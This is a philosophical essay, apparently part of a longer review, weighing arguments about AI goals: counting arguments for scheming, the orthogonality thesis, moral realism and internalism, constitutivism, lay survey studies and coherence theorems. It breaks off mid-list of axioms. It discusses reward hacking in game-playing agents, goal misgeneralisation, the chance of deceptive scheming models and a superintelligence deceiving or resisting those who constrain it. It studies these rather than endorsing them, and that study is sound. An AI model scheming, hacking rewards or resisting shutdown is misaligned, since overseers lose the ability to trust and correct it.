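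Networks can memorise in this way. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their practice examples and badly on new ones. These networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would have scored 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time, even though there were bad networks close by. Training is evidently not equally likely to produce every network that does well on the practice examples.

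Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair. But if we applied it to every position in which a die could come to rest, we would wrongly predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

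In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith defends a vaguer version of the argument. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly suggested the cinema, but this hardly shows that he avoids Chinese restaurants. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the fact that networks succeed at addition doesn't by itself show that training doesn't produce schemers. He agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than counting, just as we would stop counting restaurants if we learned that Bob hates Chinese food.

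Matthew Barnett, another respondent, agrees that counting is weak evidence but thinks 0.1% is far too confident. Developers might accidentally reward scheming through the data and tasks they choose, a worry that doesn't depend on counting.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objects that Belrose and Pope make a mathematical mistake by counting the sets of answers a network could give instead of the networks that would give each set. Suppose, for example, that a network's memory holds 1,000 bits. A rule for adding takes up 100 of them, and the other 900 can hold anything without changing the answers, so 2<sup>900</sup> settings of the memory add correctly. A table of practice problems and their answers takes up 600 bits, which leaves only 400 to determine what happens on all other problems, so at most 2<sup>400</sup> settings use the table. If every setting is equally likely, the network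 is at least 2<sup>500</sup> times as likely to add as to memorise, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn.

Hubinger's objection undermines the comparison with addition, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. To show that, we would need to know whether scheming takes up less of a network's memory than honest helpfulness. One commenter suggests that it might, because instructions to pursue whatever goal is in memory are shorter than instructions that specify helpfulness. But the commenter also points out that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Training also doesn't pick a network's settings at random, and nobody understands it well enough yet to do this count with any confidence.

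A video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another commenter describes, shows more clearly how training changes the odds. An AI was trained on a game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to find the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the practice games, the problem went away. A vast number of other strange habits would have fitted the new games equally well, but the AI learned none of them. The experiment gives some support to both sides, because the AI learned the wrong goal at first but a small change to its training corrected it.

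Defenders of counting arguments can reply that almost any reasonable way of weighting goals will give human-friendly ones a small share unless somebody builds a lot of specific information into the weighting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* discusses this point using an analogy with DNA. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a minute fraction might produce one with legs, and most might produce blobs of brain. Yet mice and most animals cleverer than mice have legs, because natural selection favours being able to move around. Training likewise puts a lot of specific information into a model, much of it from human writing.

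Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationists, who argue that evolution could never have found working proteins because they are so rare among possible ones. Mutations are random, but selection keeps the useful ones, and new proteins are usually modified versions of old ones. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike. The comparison is a good reason to reject the picture of an AI's goals as a random draw but, as Gyges acknowledges, not a reason to expect good goals. Natural selection favors features that help organisms reproduce, whether or not anyone else benefits, and it produced the malaria parasite. Similarly, training favors whatever its tests reward, so the outcome depends on how closely those tests match what people want.

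### The same definition in an optimist's hands

Steven Pinker starts from nearly the same definition of intelligence as Bostrom and finds it reassuring. In the 2019 essay where he calls goals extraneous to intelligence, he describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, so being clever is not the same as wanting to take over the world. Humans often do want to dominate their rivals, but Pinker attributes this to natural selection, a competitive process that gave us ambition along with intelligence. Engineers who design a machine don't need to include the ambition.

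Bostrom would agree with much of this. *The Superintelligent Will* warns against expecting machines to have human passions, and borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers showing giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. It would be the same mistake to assume that a machine must enjoy power because many clever humans do.

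Their shared definition implies that intelligence guarantees neither kindness nor a love of power. Bostrom uses this against people who feel safe because machines will be clever, and Pinker uses it against people who feel afraid for the same reason. Both are right, but neither Pinker nor a pessimist can infer from the definition how likely machines are to try to dominate us. Pinker's evidence that they probably won't is the difference between evolution and engineering. That evidence would be stronger if engineers wrote a model's goals by hand instead of training the model and then testing it to find out how it behaves. Pinker's argument also doesn't address the separate possibility that a machine might seek power only as a means to something else.

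### Objections from natural necessity

Other critics accept that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are conceivable but think they can't exist in the real world. The philosopher Nick Land, for example, argues that systems that use their intelligence to increase it will outcompete systems that spend effort on anything else. In his view, drives such as self-improvement, which Bostrom regards as means to other goals, will be the only final goals that survive.

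This would be a natural necessity, so Bostrom's definition can't refute it. If Land is right, Bostrom's thesis would still be true in principle. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might be possible in the way that a pencil balanced on its point is possible, but we would never expect one to last.

But Land's argument needs several empirical premises. Many AI systems would have to compete, they would have to differ in their goals, and having other goals would have to slow them down. The last premise is doubtful, because a paperclip maximiser could delay making paperclips. Suppose one system doubles its resources every year, while another spends 1% of its resources on paperclips each year and doubles the rest. After a hundred years, the first has about 2.7 times as much as the second. But if the second made no paperclips during those years, it would keep up exactly. Arbital makes this point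 about curiosity: a machine that understands why research will eventually lead to more paperclips can do research as well as one that loves knowledge. This kind of competition would eliminate impatient systems, but a patient paperclip maximiser might still win.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that reasoning arose to serve the needs of living things. Every intelligent animal we know of has needs, but all of these animals evolved on one planet. Even if machines that learn in other ways turned out to have needs, humans might not welcome those needs.

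Selection can also work on AI systems through their customers. Companies drop models that sell badly, so over time they may end up with models that are helpful, or with models that are good at seeming helpful. The outcome depends partly on how well customers and companies can tell the difference, so we can't predict it from selection alone.

There are also possibilities between Bostrom's picture and his critics'. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that we think of an AI's goal as something that may change as the AI learns and reflects, until it settles. If an AI could settle on almost any goal, designers would have great freedom and could make terrible mistakes. If every AI eventually settled on the same goal, its designers' choices would hardly matter in the long run. If there were a few dozen goals an AI could settle on, designers would need to find out which are good for humans and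 start each AI close enough to one of those to end up there.

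## Arguments that a superintelligence must be good

Several ideas from moral philosophy suggest that if every AI eventually settled on the same goal, whatever its designers intended, that goal would be a good one. They include the ideas that wisdom is part of intelligence, that we learn morality in the same way as we learn everything else, that nobody can judge an act to be right without wanting to do it, and that nobody can act at all without accepting some moral principles.

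Any of these ideas might be true of humans. But arguments that apply them to machines often include a step that holds only because of how someone has defined "wise", "judge", "rational" or "agent".

### Wisdom as part of intelligence

The argument in *The Superwisdom Thesis* has roughly this form:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse.
2. A superintelligence is far more intelligent than any human, so it is far better at telling better from worse.
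3. An agent that recognises the better option will choose it.
4. A superintelligence will therefore choose well, and will not wipe out humanity.

Abecassis presents premise 1 as a matter of definition. It is easy to accept if "better" means better for some purpose, since even a chess program has to tell better moves from worse ones. Many of the essay's examples use "better" in this sense. A sphere holds the most for its surface area, and Abecassis thinks a machine that recognises this will also recognise that other shapes are inferior. But a sphere is a poor shape for a radiator, which needs a lot of surface to give off heat, so which shape is better depends on the engineer's purpose as well as on geometry. The conclusion requires "better" to mean *morally* better, and premise 1 is much less obvious in that sense.

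Premise 3 is meant to connect recognition with action. Abecassis argues that a machine would face a contradiction if it recognised elegance and kept an inelegant goal. But a machine can recognise that a plan is cruel and carry it out without contradiction, just as it can recognise that a sphere would hold more and still build a cube.

The argument also lacks a premise that the systems companies build will meet its definition of superintelligence. In the essay's terms, a system that can't find a way to expand while preserving the Earth "fails as superintelligence", but companies might build such a system anyway. Abecassis also concedes that a superintelligence would probably deceive people who treated it as a threat and tried to constrain it. AI companies restrict their models, so even a reader who accepts the whole essay has reason to worry.

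Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention Socrates, who held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. This seems false of a man who cheats on his wife and feels guilty throughout. Socrates would have to reply that the man doesn't *really* know that it is wrong, which uses "know" in a more demanding sense than usual. Aristotle distinguished cleverness, the ability to reach whatever target one has, from practical wisdom, which also requires a good target. A machine with practical wisdom would have good aims by this definition, but a company that set out to build one might produce a machine that was merely clever.

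Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Ethics is such a domain, so Müller and Cannon, as Häggström reports, infer that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at ethical reasoning. That inference is nearly sound, although "virtually all" allows exceptions. But it concerns only how well the machine reasons, not what goals it has.

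### Testing definitions of "good"

Abecassis also has to explain what makes something valuable. According to the essay, a characteristic has objective value if it helps create, sustain or improve complex systems whose parts achieve more together than separately.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions like this: take something that fits the definition and ask whether it is good. Anyone who understands the words can answer "He is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?", but understanding the words isn't enough to answer "This makes the system more complex, but is it good?" A secret police force with thousands of informers can be very complex, and its members achieve far more together than they could alone, yet we can still ask whether it is good. Eradicating smallpox removed an intricate product of evolution. Someone could regret this without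 misusing the word "good", but most of us don't, and we aren't misusing it either. Moore would conclude that "good" does not mean "increases complexity".

Moore thought that every attempt to define "good" in terms of natural properties such as pleasure would fail this test, and he inferred that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. That doesn't follow, because "This is H2O, but is it water?" would have been a sensible question before chemists investigated water, even though water is H2O. The correct answer to a hard question about meaning may also be hard to see, like the answer to a long sum. So the test can't show that goodness and complexity are different. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are the same, because they can no longer say that this is obvious from the meaning of "good".

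The test also works well against another tempting definition, that "good" means "what a superintelligence would choose". By this definition, a superintelligence would be certain to choose what is good, even if it chose to exterminate us. But we could still ask whether the extermination was good, and the definition would not help anyone who wanted to prevent it.

### Learning morality along with everything else

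Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning what is true and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, nobody could easily remove the ethics from a highly intelligent machine without seriously damaging its other abilities. People sometimes imagine instead that engineers would build a general intelligence and then add moral rules, which somebody else could remove without making the machine less capable. Railton presents the connection as a possibility to explore, and doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be good.

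The hypothesis draws on how children learn. A baby depends on other people, so it has to learn to predict them. By about nine months babies can work out other people's goals from their behaviour, and between twelve and sixteen months they can relate means to goals. At three or four, children question rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are unfair or cause harm. Railton notes that in many societies adults give children relatively little direct moral instruction. Children seem to pick up much of their moral sense while learning to understand people, just as they pick up grammar by listening. A machine that learned to predict people might pick up a moral sense in the same way.

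Railton finds further evidence in psychopathy, a disorder whose signs include a lack of concern for others. Research has found serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes in people with the disorder, contrary to the popular image of the brilliant, calculating psychopath. They harm themselves as well as others, and find it hard to stick to long-term plans. Railton also cites two 2018 studies of psychopathy and general intelligence. One, a study of men, found deficits in general mental ability but not in perceiving emotions.

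This is evidence of a connection in humans, but it has several explanations. Poor impulse control could cause both the failed plans and some of the cruelty, and a machine might have excellent impulse control and no concern for anybody. Psychopathy also varies, and Myers and Everett cite work suggesting that people with it can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms well. If the men in the 2018 study could perceive other people's emotions normally, their lack of concern can't have come from failing to notice them.

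Railton acknowledges that some manipulative people are intelligent by ordinary measures and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that they depend on communities they could not have built. No known human community consists mainly of such people, and the communities that work together best are the least like them. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used it to gain an advantage over the others.

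This is a good argument that intelligent beings benefit from cooperation, but a weaker one that they will care about us. Cars that share all their data with one another need not care about pedestrians. A model trained on human writing can also benefit from centuries of cooperation without having cooperated with anyone, much as a manipulator benefits from living among trusting people.

Railton's argument comes closest to being definitional where he describes ethical sensitivity as a capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features". Detecting that somebody is frightened is plausibly part of general intelligence, since it helps to predict what they will do. Responding appropriately takes more than detection, since a con artist can notice the fear and exploit it. Railton recognises this difference when he discusses how a machine without feelings could have something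 like empathy, because he requires it both to model other people's states of mind and to give weight to their goals for their own sake. His evidence about learning to predict people supports the first requirement much better than the second.

### Moral understanding and moral motivation

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung uses this distinction to reply to the entanglement argument. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write the best papers on ethics, while wanting only paperclips. It would then have no reason to adopt a better goal, because that would usually mean fewer paperclips.

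The reply assumes that a consideration can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the machine already has. Humans seem to be an exception, since people do change their deepest aims after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which we don't revise. That seems doubtful, because hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause. If we insist that the drive to eat is still their final goal, we make final goals hard to change by definition.

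Dung also suggests that humans and machines may differ, and he has some evidence for this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and engineers can choose almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have become very skilled at going round in circles to collect points instead of playing as intended. Dung notes that it is still an open question whether engineers could use such varied rewards to train a machine to do complex real-world tasks well.

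According to Dung, critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and he thinks the entanglement argument doesn't attempt this. That seems unfair to Railton, who speculates that children learn so much partly because they start out curious and inclined to trust and cooperate. If machines also needed real goodwill to learn, ruthless superintelligences would be hard to build. But machines might only need to *act* cooperatively while learning. Researchers can at least test Railton's hypothesis, which predicts that removing a capable system's ethical responsiveness would badly impair its other abilities.

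Dung discusses historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in a summary for general readers, also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had other reasons to oppose a regime that persecuted them. Werner Heisenberg is the usual example of an exception, but there were others. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic supporters of Hitler.

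In the 2023 post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog quotes another argument from Aaronson. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, Aaronson argues, we could not regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. One commenter replies that most people already want to avoid hurting others, and knowledge helps them do so. Learning that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop a child from stealing, but it would not stop a psychopath. So education can improve people who already care about others without making anyone else start to care.

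### From moral truth to moral motivation

Some philosophers deny that understanding and motivation can come apart in this way. Their view gives rise to a more ambitious argument, which has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anybody thinks (*moral realism*).
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (*moral internalism*).

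If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and knowing them motivates an agent to act on them, then it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism as one of four possible challenges to Bostrom's account of AI goals, and finds all of them "far from conclusive". In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström calls the combination of views this argument needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and says he is sceptical of it. His version needs an even stronger form of internalism, on which knowing the moral truth compels an intelligent agent to act on it. He points out that such a universe would be very benign, because the laws of nature would allow matter to form intelligent beings and also guarantee that every sufficiently intelligent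 one tried to make the world better.

The premises have respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 26% favoured anti-realism. They were split on internalism, with about 41% in favour and 45% preferring *externalism*, the view that a person can sincerely judge something to be right and feel no motivation to do it. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would accept both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists. Most experts therefore apparently reject at least one premise, though a survey can't settle whether the premises are true.

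Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise. They think that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others allow that stronger motives can defeat a moral one, as when someone feels they ought to visit a sick uncle but stays home to watch football. A superintelligence with a faint wish to spare us and an overwhelming desire for paperclips would be consistent with this kind of internalism.

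Dung's main reply is to grant internalism in its strong form and work out what it implies. The standard objection to internalism is the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. We can imagine a professor of moral philosophy who gives students excellent advice and writes perceptive books about cruelty, yet feels no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. On another, the professor isn't fully competent with moral words.

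Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how anyone will behave. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. The internalist can conclude that it never made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

The argument sounds convincing because "moral judgment" can mean two things, and each meaning supports a different premise.

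| If a "moral judgment" is ... | Would a superintelligence make correct moral judgments? | Would its moral judgments motivate it? |
|---|---|---|
| a correct answer to a moral question, which it can explain and defend | Plausibly, if there are moral truths and reasoning can discover them | Not necessarily, as the amoralist shows |
| such an answer together with some motivation to act on it | Only if it has the motivation, which we would need evidence to establish | Yes, by definition |

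An internalist could object that the professor's understanding is incomplete. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp how bad pain is without being moved by it, just as nobody can fully grasp what red looks like without having seen it. An amoral machine would then lack some understanding that ordinary humans have, so it would not be better than us in every cognitive domain. But even if this view of moral knowledge is correct, it shows only that a machine without the motivation would fall short of full superintelligence. Such a machine could still be better than humans at science, persuasion and war, and the argument does not rule out someone building it.

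A perfectly moral superintelligence would not necessarily be safe for humans either. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if morality required us to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would turn all available matter, including our brains, into *hedonium*, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium, but a machine that was certain of its moral theory might not accept it. Anyone who infers that a moral superintelligence would be safe for us therefore needs a further premise about what morality requires.

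### When "likely" replaces "must"

Some defenders of the argument from moral realism claim only that a superintelligence is likely to be good. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* starts from the premise that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs. If moral realism is true, these should include true moral beliefs. The post adds that moral beliefs constrain an agent's final goals, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

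This version makes no mistake about definitions, but weak tendencies do not add up to a strong one. Statisticians measure the strength of a relationship by its correlation, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if it is perfect. Suppose that among advanced AI systems, intelligence has a correlation of 0.6 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.6 with good goals. Both relationships are fairly strong. Yet the correlation between intelligence and good goals could be anywhere from 1 down to

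0.6 × 0.6 − √(1 − 0.6²) × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28,

which would mean that the more intelligent systems tended to have *worse* goals. This could happen if, for example, intelligence improved a system's moral beliefs but also helped it to keep bad goals through training by hiding them. One commenter on the post objects along similar lines that each step gives only a direction, while the word "likely" in the conclusion suggests a size.

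Another commenter distinguishes between believing that there is an objective moral system in which an act is wrong, believing that the act is wrong, and not doing it. The post's author acknowledges in a footnote that an externalist could reject the inference from an agent's moral beliefs to its goals. There the author also makes a weaker claim, that moral beliefs give sufficiently rational agents some motivation, and grants that other motives could outweigh it.

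### "Really rational" and "genuine moral agents"

An argument can also depend mostly on one adjective, in this case "rational". Bentham's Bulldog returns to Parfit's man who doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, and argues that the man would start to mind if he were "really fully rational". In the same way, the argument goes, a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal. Bentham's Bulldog holds this view tentatively, putting the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50% and the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

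If being fully rational includes wanting what is worth wanting, then a fully rational machine has good goals by definition, but we still need to know whether training produces machines that are rational in this sense. If "rational" means only "good at reasoning", anyone who argues that a superintelligence must be good has to show that good reasoning changes a machine's goals.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a superintelligence would be good because a machine that reasons well about everything else should reason well about morality too. We have no more reason to expect an exception for morality than for black holes. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't refute this, since we can also imagine a brilliant creationist but would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

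This is a fair criticism of people who rely only on what they can imagine. But the comparison with black holes fails for motivation. A machine with false beliefs about black holes will make false predictions about the sky, and its developers can train it on the errors. If two machines both know that cruelty is wrong but only one of them minds, they could still make exactly the same predictions, so training for accuracy wouldn't favour the one that minds. The reply to the example of intelligent psychopaths is partly that humans often suffer from weakness of will and that "fully rational AIs would not", which again assumes that the machines will be fully rational.

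Sekatskaya (2026) relies on a similar phrase in the philosophy paper *Against Coercion*, which considers whether AI might come to share our values without being forced to. If moral realism is true, she argues, humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover the same moral truths, just as they could all prove the same theorem. She calls this "a decent chance, and not certainty". But she then concludes that if moral realism is true and a future AI is "a genuine moral agent", it *will* align with the objective values, whatever its designers want. She supports this by saying that a moral agent has a fundamental duty to pursue the good.

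Sekatskaya explains in the same section that a duty to pursue the good doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue it. She thinks we deserve praise and blame only because we are free to do wrong. In this sense of "moral agent", murderers are moral agents, and an AI that murders people could be one too. Her conclusion follows only if a *genuine* moral agent is one that does its duty. But then we can't tell that an AI is a genuine moral agent until we know how it behaves, so we can't use the phrase to predict its behaviour. The comparison with mathematics doesn't show that an AI would act well either, since engineers who agree on every theorem can still use them for different ends, such as designing bridges or designing bombs to destroy them.

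### Morality as a condition of agency

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive morality from what it is to act, without assuming that there are moral facts independent of us. Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism*, because it looks for standards that are part of what makes something an agent. Very roughly, she argues that to act, an agent has to unify itself and make a choice that is its own, instead of simply being moved by its strongest impulse. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution. She argues that an agent can do this only by following principles and, developing an idea of Kant's, that these must be principles it could accept as laws for every rational being. If she is right, anyone who acts is already committed to morality.

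Many things have built-in standards. A knife that won't cut is a bad knife because of what knives are. But Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral* that such standards don't determine what we should do, since we might have a conclusive reason to destroy a perfect knife that somebody is using as a weapon. Constitutivists hope that agency is different, because perhaps we can't stop being agents the way we can put down a knife.

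In a well-known 2006 objection, David Enoch asks why we should care whether we are agents. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent but without whatever aim agency requires. If we tell the shmagent that it isn't really acting unless it aims to constitute itself, it can reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Similarly, someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but that gives them no reason to stop if they would rather play another game. Enoch concludes that we would first need a reason to be agents, and the definition of agency can't supply it.

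Luca Ferrero replies that agency differs from a game like chess. We can decide that chess isn't worth playing and do something else, but whatever we do instead will also be an exercise of agency. Even asking for a reason to be an agent means weighing reasons, which is what agents do. The shmagent therefore can't challenge agency without exercising it.

This seems a good answer to a shmagent that asks for reasons. However, critics have accused constitutivists of changing the meaning of "agency" partway through the argument. Agency is hard to escape if it just means doing things for reasons, but that doesn't obviously commit anyone to morality. A richer kind of agency, which includes accepting principles that everyone could share, might well commit a being to morality, but a being could have the simpler kind without the richer one. Ferrero would have to show that the kind of agency we can't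 escape also commits us to morality.

A dangerous machine need not ask for reasons, which matters even more for predictions about AI. Enoch's shmagent is open to Ferrero's objection because it joins a philosophical debate. The objection would not work against a machine that took over factories to make paperclips and never wondered whether it ought to be an agent. Ferrero might be right that such a machine was not an agent in the fullest sense, but people would still want to stop it.

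An agent must also be able to fail to meet constitutive standards. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* says that these standards have a "double nature", describing what agents are like and prescribing what they should do. The paper finds this hard to reconcile with another part of Korsgaard's account, although she accepts that agency comes in degrees. If an agent that breaks moral principles is still an agent, though a defective one, then a superintelligence could break them too, as humans do every day. If something that breaks them badly enough is no longer an agent, then we can't call a machine an agent until we know that it respects them.

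A related argument rests on Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency, which Myers and Everett summarise as the claim that agents who want to be logically consistent must respect the basic rights of other agents. Gewirth argues that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to every other agent. In 2008 Waser, a writer on AI, suggested that AI systems under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems for this kind of reason. But an agent can need something without claiming a right to it. A chess player who wants to win can recognise that the opponent wants the same thing, and try to stop them without being inconsistent. A machine that needed electricity could likewise see that a hospital needed it too, and take it anyway. If the machine never claimed a right to the electricity, it would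 not contradict itself by denying the hospital that right.

### Whether people expect smarter machines to be kinder

Most people have never heard of moral internalism, but many seem to expect intelligent machines to be good. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with almost 3,900 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

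In one study, 695 people in Britain read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read only about intelligence rated the highly intelligent man and AI as more moral than the unintelligent ones. In another study, 739 people read that Tom or OmegaAI had started out low in intelligence or morality and then improved dramatically, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. When the improvement was in intelligence, morality ratings rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

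These participants might have meant only that a smarter machine would understand morality better, which would be reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (such as knowing moral norms and foreseeing harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve "whatever goal" Tom or OmegaAI was working towards. This definition is very close to Bostrom's and leaves morality out.

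In a study of 362 people who read this definition, a large increase in intelligence had the following effects on average ratings, again on seven-point scales.

| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |

The effect on moral motivation was smaller than the effect on moral competence, but it was about twice as large for the machine, OmegaAI, as for the man, Tom. Another 365 people estimated directly how much the increase in intelligence would change each quality, and they expected both to rise in Tom and in OmegaAI.

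In the last study, participants expected the increase in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Those who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a bigger rise in trustworthiness and less danger. Once Myers and Everett took motivation into account, expecting a bigger rise in competence was associated with slightly less trust.

The studies are limited because their participants were British volunteers on an online platform who rated imaginary characters they knew almost nothing about. Someone who has to rate a machine's morals and knows only that it is intelligent may rely on that one fact. Some participants may also have assumed, sensibly, that a company able to build a brilliant machine would have taken care to make it safe. Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they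 attribute largely to deliberate safety training. It would be reasonable to expect better morals because of that training, but not from a model whose developers had skipped it.

The studies also don't show that people think intelligent machines are good *by definition*. Participants who read the narrow definition still expected some moral motivation, though nothing in the definition implied it. Either they were predicting how intelligence affects machines, or they soon went back to the everyday meaning of the word. Readers may therefore expect an intelligent machine to be kind even when a writer defines "intelligence" as skill at reaching goals.

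## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI must maximise utility

Another well-known argument concerns the structure of an AI's goals rather than whether they are good. It has three steps:

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Advanced AI systems will not lose things in this way.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore be expected utility maximisers.

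An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, we give each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. For example, an 80% chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 8, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed outcome worth 7. The agent doesn't have to do the calculation, as long as its choices match the result. Many people who accept the argument also predict that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown, which the next section discusses.

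Supporters often state the argument strongly. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro writes that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives unless these are explicitly counteracted, including a drive to represent their goals as utility functions. In an earlier paper, quoted by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Omohundro wrote that the preferences of any agent that avoids vulnerabilities "must be representable by a utility function". In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky writes that failing to fit the expected utility model "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". A *dominated strategy* is a plan that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed.

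Both writers also qualify these claims. Omohundro's "must" applies only if the agent is to avoid vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how an advanced AI would look to us "by default and barring special cases", and in a footnote he calls the essay's demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For this argument, a *coherence theorem* would be a proof of step 1.

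### Money pumps

The simplest argument for step 1 uses circular preferences. Suppose an AI that buys cars for its owner prefers red cars to blue ones, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay $10 for any swap to a colour it prefers. It starts with a green car and $100, and a dealer makes it three offers.

| Offer | Car afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Green | $100 |
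| Blue for green | Blue | $90 |
| Red for blue | Red | $80 |
| Green for red | Green | $70 |

The AI has its original car back but has lost $30, and the dealer can start again. After ten swaps the AI has a blue car and no money, when it could have stopped after the first swap with a blue car and $90. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

Any of the six ways to rank three colours would protect the AI from the pump, so the pump doesn't show which colour it should prefer. The argument assumes that the AI cares about money, but Yudkowsky points out that money can stand for anything the agent could use, such as time. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis.

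Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible and has $1 million to spend. A liver transplant that would save one child costs the whole budget. The hospital could instead buy and use ten dialysis machines, which cost $100,000 each and save three lives each, so paying for the transplant would save one life instead of thirty. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if there were a price for a life, for example by accepting every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refusing any that costs more. (An option too big for the budget can be an exception.) The administrator may never think about such a price, and may be horrified by the idea.

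This is a real result, but it assumes that the administrator wants to save as many lives as possible. Someone who thought it wrong to abandon a particular child might choose the transplant without making a mistake by their own standards.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that people cite most often in this debate. It is about preferences between *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes a probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 100%. The theorem has four axioms:

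- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
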